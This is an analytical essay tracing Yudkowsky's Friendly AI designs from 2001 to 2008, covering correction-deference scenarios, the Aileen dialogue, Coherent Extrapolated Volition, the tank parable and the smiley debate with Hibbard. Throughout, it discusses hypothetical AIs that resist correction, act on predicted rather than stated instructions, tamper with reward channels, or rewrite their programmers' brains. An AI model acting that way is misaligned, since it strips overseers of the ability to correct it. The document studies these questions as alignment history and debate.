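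The AI in Scenario 3 accepts correction but acts without waiting for it. For Scenario 4, Yudkowsky tied external reference semantics more closely into the AI's thinking and added two kinds of training. "Ethical injunctions" are rules that the AI never breaks, on the grounds that an apparently good reason for breaking one is more likely to be a mistake. In "wisdom tournaments", the AI practices on imagined failures, asking how it would have coped with them. In this scenario, the AI notices that its goal seems to call for copies of the programmer, but remembers that it has been wrong about its goals before. Checking would take ten seconds and, if the AI is wrong, would save the Midwest. It asks the programmer, who says no.

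### Aileen's objection

Anand then asked what the theory depended on and how it might fail. In *Re: QUES: CFAI +* (2002), Yudkowsky replied with an imagined conversation between a programmer and Aileen, an AI with causal validity semantics. The programmer points out that the people in the scenarios are horrified by what they have built, while the AIs cannot see what is missing. Aileen should therefore treat programmers' horror as a sign that something went wrong when it was built.

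An AI can be right to continue even when its programmers are horrified. Selfish programmers who hoped to become kings of the world, for example, might be horrified to find that their AI had grown wiser and turned altruistic. When Aileen, the AI, asks how this case differs from the scenarios, the programmer says that the selfish people would change their minds if they became more intelligent, and the people in the scenarios would not. Aileen can't observe this, so it would have to predict it. Until it is well beyond human intelligence, it should assume that the horrified programmers are right, even if that seems impossible, because somebody can probably repair the damage if it wrongly gives in, but probably not if it wrongly refuses.

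Aileen replies that this may not work. The AIs in the scenarios reached their mistakes by reasoning from their foundations. Aileen can store a rule about horrified programmers, but in a real case its own foundations would override the rule, and it would believe it was right. It could follow the rule only by distorting its reasoning.

The programmer suggests that Aileen give every statement some chance of being false. Aileen finds that this helps only a little, because doubting everything gives it no particular reason to side with the programmers. The programmer then points out that all of Aileen's reasoning depends on the programmers' intentions. If Aileen has really caught them in an error, it will probably still see the error after cooperating for a while, so it loses little by waiting. Aileen says it can now represent the rule.

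Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the conversation, so Aileen's agreement is not evidence that a real AI would agree. The argument also works only on an AI that already regards its programmers' intentions as the source of its goals. The AI in Scenario 1 could follow every step and still say "So what?" Aileen also deduces an exception, which the programmer confirms. If, to get its agreement, the programmers start contradicting what they told it about recognizing mistakes, they are probably wrong and it should not give in. Aileen would have to tell an honest change of mind from an attempt to get around its safeguards, and if it judged badly, it could resist a correction it needed.

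Yudkowsky warned that a team having such a conversation would be badly behind in its Friendliness work, since an AI able to follow it would already be very intelligent. But he was "tentatively ready" to call the design "structurally inescapable". He wrote that anything he could imagine going wrong should also look wrong to the AI, because the AI has a model of him as a fallible programmer. That protection doesn't cover errors in the model itself.

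Aileen also asks whether the rule about horrified programmers will hold forever, and the programmer says no. The 2001 document calls the point at which the programmers' words stop mattering the "Bayesian Boundary". Beyond it, the AI understands the programmers well enough to predict everything they would say, so it learns nothing when they speak. In terms of the 100,000 worlds, it already knows which column it is in. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to carry out the instructions that the programmers *would* have given for valid reasons, whether or not they gave them, though he granted that this would be annoying in a human.

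The AI therefore has a reason to ask only while it can learn something from the answers. If its idea of a valid reason is wrong when it crosses the boundary, protests will not correct that idea, because the AI has already foreseen and accounted for them. This is why Yudkowsky wanted causal validity semantics in place while people could still change the AI from outside.

### Where the wish to defer comes from

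None of these devices would work on an AI that did not already care. Yudkowsky acknowledged that being created by humans would not prove to "an arbitrary general intelligence" that it should serve a human purpose. He thought people would prefer "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", an argument that would give the right goals to a mind that had none, but he didn't have one. If someone deleted all of an AI's Friendly philosophy, the AI could not rebuild it from the fact that programmers had once typed it in. He hoped that the AI would then find nothing desirable and shut down in an orderly way, but only because the programmers had prepared it to do so.

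He challenged anyone who thought the AI might adopt some other purpose to explain where that purpose would come from. An AI with causal validity semantics that found a stray goal in its code would see it as an error like a flipped bit and have no reason to adopt it. This is a fair reply to people who expect an AI to develop wishes of its own, but it helps less with Scenario 1, where the bad goal came from the programmer and the AI was already using it to judge everything else.

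The design is therefore consistent with the argument that knowing what its makers meant would not by itself make an AI care. Learning what its programmer meant changes what Scenario 3's AI does because its goals already refer to what he was trying to build. In the formula, the correction changes P, and this affects the AI's actions because U is about the programmers' intentions.

The programmers would have to get that reference right and give the AI enough good content to start from. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could free itself of rationalization as long as it began with a belief that altruism is good and rationalization is bad. He added that where the belief came from should not matter, "so long as it's there".

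He did not fully settle how the AI should decide which causes of a programmer's opinions are valid. Sympathy and prejudice both affect what people say about morality, so a complete causal history of their opinions would include both. His answer was that the AI would judge each shaper by the others, as a human philosopher judges parts of a philosophy by the whole. He distinguished this from circular logic, in which a principle justifies itself. But the AI could reject prejudice this way only if most of its shapers already weighed against it. He admitted he was "still slightly shaky" on where validity ultimately comes from.

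In emails from 2002, Yudkowsky suggested that "normative" could at first mean whatever the programmers called normative. Later, they would recognize that the AI's judgment was better than theirs, and from then on the AI would have to decide for itself how far back to trace its morality. He gave no test for distinguishing an AI that had surpassed its programmers' judgment from one that had only learned to impress them.

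The computer scientist Bill Hibbard also objected, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), that neither the institute's guidelines nor the matching parts of the 2001 document rigorously defined "valid", "good", "mistaken" or "programmers' intentions". He worried that corporations and governments could define these terms to suit themselves. He pointed out that the document's final definition of Friendliness requires the AI to separate what all humans share from what is peculiar to individuals. He argued that only a superintelligence could do that, so the programmers would have to choose the values that guided the AI until it became one. When someone defended the guidelines as a plan for minds that derive their own values, he answered that a mind can derive values only from other values.

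In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky rejected the politics but conceded the point about definitions, calling the 2001 document "confessedly incomplete". He was less afraid that people would choose selfish definitions than that they would choose definitions that did not do what they expected. He wrote that a finished theory would have to consist entirely of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. Keystrokes meet that standard, but including the intentions behind them would require specifying how to compute the intentions from the keystrokes, which he could not yet do.

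## Why was the 2001 design abandoned?

Yudkowsky gave up the 2001 design in stages. He was still defending it in June 2002, but by the end of that year, as he later remembered it, he had decided that he was not ready to build an AI. In May 2004 he proposed a different goal for Friendly AI, and in January 2005 he was still looking for a way to have an AI check its goals against its programmers' intentions. Neither the 2004 proposal nor his autobiographical posts of 2008 go through the design and explain which parts had failed.

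The texts give some support to three explanations: the design may have been too vague for anyone to build, it may have relied too heavily on the AI to interpret intentions that nobody had specified, or Yudkowsky's view of intelligence may have changed so much that the design no longer made sense to him. His new view of intelligence seems to have raised the standard he expected a design to meet. The 2001 design fell short of that standard mainly because he could not say how an AI would work out what the programmers meant from their keystrokes.

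### A defense that already gave ground

Yudkowsky meant the 2001 document to make the choice of programmers irrelevant, so it called for the AI that the best possible programmer would have built. In his June 2002 reply to Anand, he wrote that people often thought it was about how to stop AIs from turning on us.

He wanted this for both practical and moral reasons. A seed AI might last forever, or make a choice with permanent effects. If the outcome depended on small differences between programmers, any flaw in the programmers would put humanity's future at risk. He also thought that a small team building such an AI would be acting on behalf of everyone else, so giving it their own moral outlook would amount to theft. He proposed a "Law of Programmer Symmetry", which said that programmers should follow only a strategy they would be comfortable seeing another team follow.

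Yudkowsky still considered the 2001 account of Friendliness, which centered on respect for what people want for themselves, the best he had. But he was leaning slightly toward an AI that respected people's freedom and also had moral views of its own. A majority vote among the people involved with the AI could settle those views, but he leaned against this because following a vote might not be the same as having a morality, and he wanted to build "an independent moral philosopher". Two years later he proposed an AI that took its direction from humanity as a whole.

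Yudkowsky also admitted that a young AI might understand a description of this process but would have to be very mature to carry it out. If the AI began improving itself rapidly while still well below human intelligence, the programmers might have to let it proceed with much of its target undefined. They would give it a "definition of the definition of the definition" of Friendliness and rely on it to fill in the rest. Yudkowsky thought that getting this right might be the critical practical challenge. He suggested letting the young AI practice on similar problems but did not say how to write such a definition.

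### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky described what happened next in a series of blog posts in September 2008. The website Read the Sequences reprints two of them, *That Tiny Note of Discord* and *My Naturalistic Awakening*. In 1997 he had believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. Friendly AI began in 2000 as a "backup" in case he was wrong and a superintelligence did not get its motives from pure logic. He was thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably prefer not to die even if life turned out to be meaningless.

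In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realized what they would have done. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the 1997 goal system would have wiped out humanity and converted everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

The design Yudkowsky condemned in these posts was therefore the one from 1997. He did say that in 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure", though he did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could really turn everything into paperclips. This account is hard to reconcile with the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe in the 2001 document. Yudkowsky warned readers that his memory might be unreliable. He could not bear to reread his old writing, people who had been there had already corrected him once, and he was unsure of the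 order of events and even the year.

He traced the change to a science fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced a particular outcome without any thinking. When he compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, he saw that all three narrow the range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". An AI of this kind could steer the future anywhere, depending on its utility function.

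After this, some familiar ways of talking about goals stopped making sense to him, such as "an AI realizing that its goals aren't what the programmers really meant". He wrote that such statements "somehow don't translate" to something that only steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. If someone sets the device in the story to produce the wrong outcome, it produces that outcome, and nothing in it could care what the person had wanted.

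This remark is the closest the 2008 posts come to criticizing the 2001 design, since Scenario 3 depends on an AI having this realization. But the remark doesn't show that such an AI is impossible, since a utility function can refer to the programmers' intentions. The new view rules out only the assumption that intelligence alone would make an AI care, which Yudkowsky had already rejected in 2001.

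In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had built careful arguments for going ahead despite the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now thought he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. That meant saying "I'm not ready", which he thought greatly lowered a researcher's status in a field that expected either code or a request for money to write some. The 2001 design was supposed to produce an AI that could repair mistakes its makers hadn't foreseen, but he no longer thought this justified starting before they knew the repair would work.

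In the comments on that post, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He thought they would also take longer than their rivals, so their work would be unlikely to affect the first powerful AI. Yudkowsky answered that problems of Friendly AI *are* problems of AI, with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. He wrote that "Do the right thing" was "not a module, it is the AI". According to the Alignment Forum's summary, the 2001 document covered the design of goal systems but not the architecture of intelligence. By 2008, Yudkowsky no longer seemed to think anyone could work out the two separately.

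### From the programmers to humanity

Yudkowsky (2004) presented *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an update to the part of the theory that says what a Friendly AI should aim at. He left out the technical side and did not mention the 2001 document by name, but he described how he had first approached the problem. He first asked what would happen if the programmers made a mistake, then looked for a utility function that people could correct and that would stay correctable when the AI rewrote itself.

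External reference semantics was supposed to solve this problem. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known the mathematics but not the standard terms, so he had made up "silly names" of his own. He judged his earlier theory "not even close" to right, although he could see the foundations of the new proposal in it.

He now divided Friendly AI into three tasks. Programmers had to make a goal stay the same while the AI rewrote itself, choose something good for the AI to do, and find a framework for goals that would not automatically wipe out humanity. He thought the framework was the hard part. For comparison, he listed some easier ways to wipe out humanity:

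- Find a few techniques that work, perhaps without understanding why, and combine them into an AI that improves itself.
- Build an AI that modifies itself partly by chance and keeps no fixed goal, as in directed evolution.
- Build an AI that reliably preserves its goal, without knowing how to choose one "that does what the programmer thinks it does".
- Let increasing computer power make up for a lack of understanding.

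In the case of the reliably preserved goal, the programmers have made the goal stable, so the AI keeps pursuing exactly what they wrote. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI whose goal is the reward it gets when people press a button because it has pleased them. It might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. Like the AI in Scenario 2, it has a goal that is only a proxy for what the programmers wanted.

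The proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called the request Fred's "decision" and said Fred's "volition" was for box B, because Fred would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky advised anyone who found a genie in a bottle to lock it away unless it paid attention to volitions.

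An AI would have to extrapolate much further to answer larger questions. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The AI was to work out what everyone would want in this way, if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act where the results agreed. If the results were too chaotic to predict, a young AI would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

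The 2001 AI, like its replacement, was supposed to outgrow its programmers' opinions by tracing them back to something all humans share. But it would start with a few programmers' statements, whereas the new AI would consider everyone's wishes from the start. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. They could choose the initial procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes might then replace, but they could not adjust it once it was running. They could still stop it before they set it irrevocably in motion: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He also considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

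Yudkowsky defended this restriction by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would ignore it. They need advice that he would have reason to accept and that could correct even a fundamental error, which means they should follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to extrapolate from all of humanity. The reasoning extends the Law of Programmer Symmetry to people whose values the programmers detest.

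Christian Rovner, a questioner, worried that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the rest. Yudkowsky agreed that his proposal did not rule this out. He refused to add a list of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and because he thought choosing the outcome in advance would mean taking over the world. This left the off switch as the main protection, apart from the hope that people would be kinder when extrapolated.

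The programmers would also have to write a procedure that actually extrapolated people's volitions. Yudkowsky pointed out that the name alone would not guarantee this, since someone could give it to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. The programmers therefore still had to get an intention into the code, even after changing the AI's target from their own intentions to humanity's wishes.

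### An AI that checks the link

Eight months later, Yudkowsky (2005) returned to this gap in a message dated January 21, *Technical definitions of FAI*. He wanted a guarantee that an AI would remain Friendly, in the form of a precise model in which any other outcome had almost no probability. He therefore defined Friendliness, in the technical sense, as an "invariant", a property that someone could prove an AI would keep however often it improved itself.

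A proof would not be enough if the programmers had chosen the wrong invariant. Yudkowsky gave the example of a self-improving version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a reward-maximizing agent, with a proof that it would always maximize its "reward channel". The programmers have in mind a big green button attached to the machine, but the AI might make the channel refer to an internal counter that it can easily increase. The counter would still fit the formal definition, so the theorem would hold without ensuring what the programmers wanted.

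Yudkowsky called the link between human intention and human design "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable", because human intelligence was too. He wanted an AI to examine the whole process that had produced it, including its programmers' fallible thinking, and report anything a person would call a mistake. It should even check whether people had intended this method of checking. He did not want to start an AI merely hoping that "my keystrokes match my dreams". He hoped for a formal theory that would let the AI confirm with, say, 90% probability that its design matched human intentions, far less certainty than he expected for the hardware.

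This is very close to causal validity semantics, although he no longer used the name. The demand for a formal theory was new, and he admitted he was still trying to work one out. He divided the remaining work into four problems: define a class of invariants that a self-improving AI could provably keep, build an AI that proves it keeps one, find a way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and "Intend something good."

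*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* mainly addresses the last of these. In the message, carrying out "the collective volition of humankind" appears as an example of an intention that programmers would still have to translate, a task the 2001 design had left to the AI. The AI can check the translation only if someone has already specified what counts as the programmers' intention. If that specification is wrong, the AI may approve a bad goal. Having the AI check the specification too doesn't clearly help, because it might use the same mistaken standard.

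### What Yudkowsky disowned

Yudkowsky later disowned the 2001 document much more broadly than these texts do, without saying what was wrong with any particular mechanism. In a notice on his homepage, he told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called his writing from 2002 and 2003 doubtful. He wrote in a blog comment that nothing in the document represented his current thinking unless he explicitly said so. He thought his 2004 proposal, his blog posts or a good AI textbook had replaced everything in it.

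Others were less sure. About ten years after the document appeared, a reader noticed that the institute's FAQ still linked to it and asked whether it was worth reading. In the discussion, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, one participant said the 2004 proposal had largely made it obsolete. Another thought people needed it to understand why Yudkowsky had made that proposal, and a third knew people at the institute who thought it made important points found nowhere else.

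Yudkowsky kept the aim of having an AI defer to intent until at least January 2005, more than two years after the change in his view of intelligence that he described in 2008. By 2004 he had ruled out giving the programmers' wishes any special authority over the future, but he still wanted the AI to compare its code with what they had been trying to write.

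## What did the 2008 essay on AI and global risk argue?

On June 4, 2006, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković were editing. In the covering message, *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he called the chapter the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect to it any links to *Creating Friendly AI*, the 2001 document it replaced. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, but a revised draft of the chapter is dated August 31, 2006, so the essay is older than most of the blog essays that readers usually group with it. Yudkowsky wrote it about a year and a half after asking for a formal theory that would let an AI check its design against its makers' intentions.

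His other chapter for the book, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), begins with the remark that few people would prefer to destroy the world. He worried about someone pressing a button while confidently believing that it did something else. So Yudkowsky opened the AI chapter by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In most of the essay, the makers misunderstand the AI rather than the other way around.

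### Why people picture human minds

In 2001, Yudkowsky had listed human motives that an AI would lack. In the 2008 essay, he spent more time on why people keep imagining them. If a biological adaptation needs ten genes, and each gene is present in half the members of a species, only one member in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have all ten. Yudkowsky concluded that complex mental machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has it. Humans therefore share the same basic emotions and can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works so well that they also do it with things that are not human.

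Knowing better does little to prevent this mistake. In an experiment by Barrett and Keil that Yudkowsky described, people who firmly believed God could be in many places at once retold stories as if God dealt with one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimeter of the earth. They made the same mistake, though less often.

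Yudkowsky's 2008 essay uses an example from old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. Someone objects that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects. The illustrator replies that the alien will notice how much softer human women's skin is and re-engineer itself to like soft skin. Yudkowsky answers that the alien might be able to do this but would have no reason to want to. The same answer applies to anyone who expects an AI to notice what its makers value and start valuing it too.

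Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with every human inside one tiny circle. Two AI designs, he wrote, might be "less similar to one another than you are to a petunia." He therefore distrusted any sentence that began "AIs will", whether it predicted robot armies or a cure for cancer. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program does, even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply because they use designs they understand. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to do the same by choosing one powerful design whose effects they could predict with good reason. The range of possible minds means we can't assume that an intelligent machine would resemble a person, though it doesn't show which designs engineers are likely to choose.

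### What an AI could do and what it would do

Yudkowsky argued that an AI's ability to do something does not show that it would want to do it. He called this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. His example was the argument that, because a more intelligent cook can make a larger cheesecake, superintelligent machines will fill the future with cheesecakes the size of cities. He found the same mistake in the argument that we should not build AI because it could wipe out humanity, and in the argument that we should build it because it could save millions of lives.

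Yudkowsky found the same mistake in a common objection to Friendly AI, that an AI able to edit its own code could remove any of its makers' constraints. Being able to remove a constraint does not mean the AI would choose to. Yudkowsky said he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently preferred that people not die.

He then admitted that treating ability and motive as separate parts was itself a human way of looking at minds, though a useful one. For a more general description, he used his idea of an optimization process, which steers the future toward a target. His example was a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport because he knows where the friend is trying to go. The same holds for a powerful AI, so someone who is wrong about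 its target will also be wrong about the outcome.

Yudkowsky had ruled out the step from "could kill everyone" to "would kill everyone", so he needed to say something about the AI's target before he could conclude that people would die.

### "The AI does not hate you"

In a later part of the essay, Yudkowsky considered how quickly an AI might act. He imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one and so does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind would look for faster tools than human hands. He guessed that it might obtain molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, about a week after it learned to predict how proteins fold. He stressed that he had made this route up and that a more intelligent mind might find a better one.

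An unFriendly AI with such tools would not need robot armies or blackmail. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky wrote that this would be fatal unless the AI chose between arrangements by how they affected existing things, such as living creatures and people. In a sentence that later writers quote, he added that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it has other uses for your atoms.

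"The AI" here is an unFriendly AI with nanotechnology, though out of context this can sound like a prediction about AI in general. In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky imagined a Friendly AI with the same tools, which might get rid of disease. His claim is that people will die, even though the AI has nothing against them, if it can rearrange matter on this scale, has a use for the matter in their bodies, and has a target that takes no account of them.

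The passage describes a pure case of indifference, and its point holds whether or not the AI understands its makers. Yudkowsky did not say how the AI came to have such a target. Its makers may have chosen it deliberately or made an error in the code.

One could also reply to the sentence that an indifferent AI might leave people alone. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a later LessWrong post, answers that reply by pointing to the large amount of energy in the biosphere. In 2001, Yudkowsky had argued that turning matter into computers or machinery would help with many different goals. Both arguments make it more plausible that an indifferent AI would have a use for us, but neither shows that this is true for every possible goal.

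An earlier passage in the essay describes evolution in nearly the same words. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution is neither friendly nor hateful, but will not leave people alone either. Biologists before the 1960s had expected evolution to produce results that people would find nice, and had thought up reasons why it should. The comparison is helpful because nobody supposes that natural selection has misunderstood what we want.

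### Building the wrong thing

Yudkowsky loosely divided failed attempts at Friendly AI into two categories. In a philosophical failure, the makers try to build the wrong thing, so they would not help anyone even if they succeeded. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way they think it does. He warned that the line between the two was thin and that a project could fail in both ways.

Yudkowsky's philosophical example was an AI built to implement communism, though he said any favorite political system would do. The first communists, as he told it, were idealists who expected people to work shorter hours and live better. Their choice combined a prediction about what communism would lead to with a judgment that this would be good. An AI could correct the prediction, just as one built before Copernicus could have stopped believing that the sun orbits the earth. But if the programmers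 made communism itself the goal, the AI would keep pursuing it even after correcting the prediction, because it would no longer need a reason to do so.

In this example, the AI is indifferent because its programmers gave it the wrong goal. It may discover that communism makes people miserable, and may know that its programmers wanted people to be happy, but its only goal is to implement communism. Yudkowsky objected that the programmers had given it a fixed decision without telling it how to re-evaluate "the fallible process which produced that decision." Shaper/anchor semantics was supposed to let the AI do this in the 2001 design, but the 2008 essay repeats the objection without including that mechanism.

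He compared the alternative to writing a chess program. Programmers who want it to play better than they do can't program the moves in directly. They have to program a search for winning moves, so they give up predicting the moves but still control what counts as winning. This helps only if they can define winning, which is easy in chess.

### Tanks and smiles

Yudkowsky took his technical example from Bill Hibbard's 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Hibbard proposed building machines whose basic emotion was unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

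Yudkowsky's objection begins with a story in which the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set, and test it on the rest. It gets every one right. The Pentagon then tries it on its own photos and finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

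The tank incident may never have happened. Yudkowsky said in a footnote that he could find no first-hand report. In one of the retellings he cited, Fraser (1998) admits that the story might be apocryphal but says this "doesn't really matter". Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) reported that almost everyone in the field had heard it. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later wrote in an email that the story came from him. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier about a network that could detect tanks, and standing up to say that it had probably just learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. In Fredkin's version, the tanks were in the sunny picture, and he suggested the weather explanation from the audience rather than the Pentagon discovering it.

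*Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a LessWrong post about the essay's use of the story, calls it a parable, and a parable is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. More than one rule can fit the same examples. If the test photos share an accidental feature with the training photos, passing the test cannot show which rule the network has learned. The story isn't evidence of how often this happens, or that it would happen with smiles.

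Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling human faces might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, he asked, would a superintelligence that took its values from that network cover the galaxy with molecular smileys? He had raised nearly the same objection in May 2003, when he told Hibbard that "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a similar goal. He added that the plan would seem to work as long as the AI could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

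The essay argues that the flaw in the AI's goals would stay hidden at first. While the AI is weak, it can only produce smiles by doing things people like, so it passes every test. Once it has nanotechnology, it can make smileys directly. The programmers could have changed its goals during the early period, but they saw nothing wrong. If they try later, the AI may resist and will probably win.

Yudkowsky thought the change could come quickly. He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, whose behavior depended on how many further reactions each one set off. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement produces about 1,667 in all (1 ÷ 0.0006) before the process dies out. At 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. Researchers might cross from one figure to the other without taking what looked like a large step.

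The tank network and the smile-seeking AI fail in different ways. The network has no representation of its makers' wishes, so it can't be indifferent to them or mistaken about them. It fails because its makers did not manage to specify tanks. As Yudkowsky pictured Hibbard's plan, a network like this would supply the AI's values, and the AI would keep using it even after coming to understand people well. Once nobody can correct the goal, the early error becomes indifference to what the makers meant, as in the 2001 scene where the AI answers "So what?"

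Yudkowsky expected readers to object that the AI would surely know this wasn't what its makers meant. He did not deny that it would, but answered that "The code is the AI." There is no separate, sensible AI that reads the code and decides whether to follow it or hand it back as wrong.

Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might write code that cares whether they wrote the wrong code. Programmers had an old joke about such an instruction, called DWIM for "Do What I Mean". But someone would have to write it, and could get it wrong. If they defined it as maximizing the programmers' satisfaction with the code, the AI might rewrite their brains, as in the 2001 scenario about the satisfied programmer. Yudkowsky called DWIM "a major, nontrivial technical challenge of Friendly AI", but did not say this outcome was inevitable.

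### Hibbard's reply

The day after the draft appeared, Hibbard replied that he had never proposed using the army's kind of neural network. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, they could also build a system that recognized human expressions better than any person could, and tiny smileys would not fool it. He also objected that the essay attacked an old idea. By 2004 he had proposed that the machine keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, instead of relying on a fixed recognizer.

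Hibbard made the charge most sharply in his public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), which the essay mentions in a footnote. He wrote that Yudkowsky assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley from a human face, and called these "obvious contradictory assumptions".

Yudkowsky replied that people judge how stupid a result is by how far it is from what they wanted. He said he had been stuck in this habit for some years. The tank network looks foolish only to someone who wanted it to find tanks. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photos, would have given the same result. He told Hibbard he was arguing that the proposal would destroy the world.

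A week later, Yudkowsky gave a more precise answer. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling human, since even a simple program can tell two pictures apart by checking whether they are identical. But he was concerned with whether the AI would put them in the same *category*. He imagined training an AI on three human smiles as positive examples and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative ones. The AI then becomes more advanced and encounters 18 new things, including two human smiles, three smileys, some galaxies and some nanofactories. The programmers want it to count only the two human smiles as positive, but a rule that counts all five smiles and smileys would fit the training examples just as well.

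There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort 18 things into two groups, and the 15 training examples do not logically rule out any of them. An AI has to favor some ways of extending the examples over others, and the new pictures do not show which way the programmers prefer. Yudkowsky concluded that the programmers would have to put additional information into the AI beforehand, which more computing power would not supply.

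This removes the contradiction, because an AI can see every difference between a smiley and a face and still count both, just as someone who collects anything with a cat on it can tell a mug from a poster. But it doesn't follow that the AI would count smileys. That depends on how it generalizes from examples, and Yudkowsky had no particular learning method to examine.

Hibbard had a better reply than the charge of contradiction. He argued that people know what one another mean because they mostly agree about categories, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. People would keep correcting the AI when it met things that were not in its training, and those corrections could supply the missing information.

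Yudkowsky had anticipated this in his description of the 2004 proposal. He suggested that the AI might fill the world with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Recordings can stand in for agreement just as smileys can stand in for happiness. Hibbard answered that the consensus about what counts as a human was very clear. But the AI's reward has to respect that consensus, and it is not enough for the AI to know about it. Hibbard assumed that his reward would refer to real human agreement, while Yudkowsky assumed that it would refer to whatever signal the agreement produced. Neither described a system in enough detail to settle which of these the reward would refer to.

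Hibbard also asked for a harder test and listed six conditions for a stronger version of his plan. For instance, the AI would treat the dead as maximally unhappy, which would remove any motive to kill unhappy people, and it would average happiness across people, so it would gain nothing by increasing their number. Yudkowsky called this rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The conditions address real ways that maximizing happiness could go wrong, but they all assume that the AI already has the right concepts of "human" and "happy", which was the point in dispute.

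Yudkowsky returned to the case in his August 24 blog post *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He quoted the 2001 proposal again, noting that it came from a peer-reviewed journal and that Hibbard had later written a book about it, to show that it was not a straw man. He also quoted what he called Hibbard's "indignant reply" and retold the tank story, still without an original source.

In the essay, Yudkowsky had treated the smileys as a technical failure, in which the code doesn't do what its author thinks. In the post, he attributed the problem more to the complexity of human categories, which people underestimate because using them takes no effort. "Happy" feels like a simple property that a few examples would convey, but those examples convey it mainly to other people, who already classify things in much the same way. This moves the argument toward the claim that human values are hard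 to specify. Even an AI that is good at learning about people could fail in this way, because the difficulty is in getting its goal to use the category that people had in mind.

### What had changed since 2001

The 2001 document explains at length why an AI would not resent its makers or twist their wishes out of spite. It mentions an AI that would use human bodies as raw material, but only as one item in a list of convergent subgoals. The 2008 essay makes that item its main picture of how an AI could kill everyone. It still mentions malice, but as something people wrongly imagine, with examples such as robot armies and disgusted film villains. The literal-minded genies of the Devil's Contract no longer appear.

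Yudkowsky had also become less hopeful that an AI's early mistakes would give warning. In 2001 he expected perhaps a hundred innocent mistakes before one affected Friendliness. In the 2008 essay's smile example, the AI makes no visible mistakes until it is too powerful to correct.

The largest change is in the remedy. Yudkowsky left out external reference semantics, shapers and the AI that sees itself as a botched piece of work. Instead, he mostly listed things a good design must not depend on. Programmers should not count on monitoring the AI, rewriting it against its will or keeping control of a reward button. They should assume that it can read and change all of its own code. He wrote that the "indispensable protection" is an AI that does not want to hurt you.

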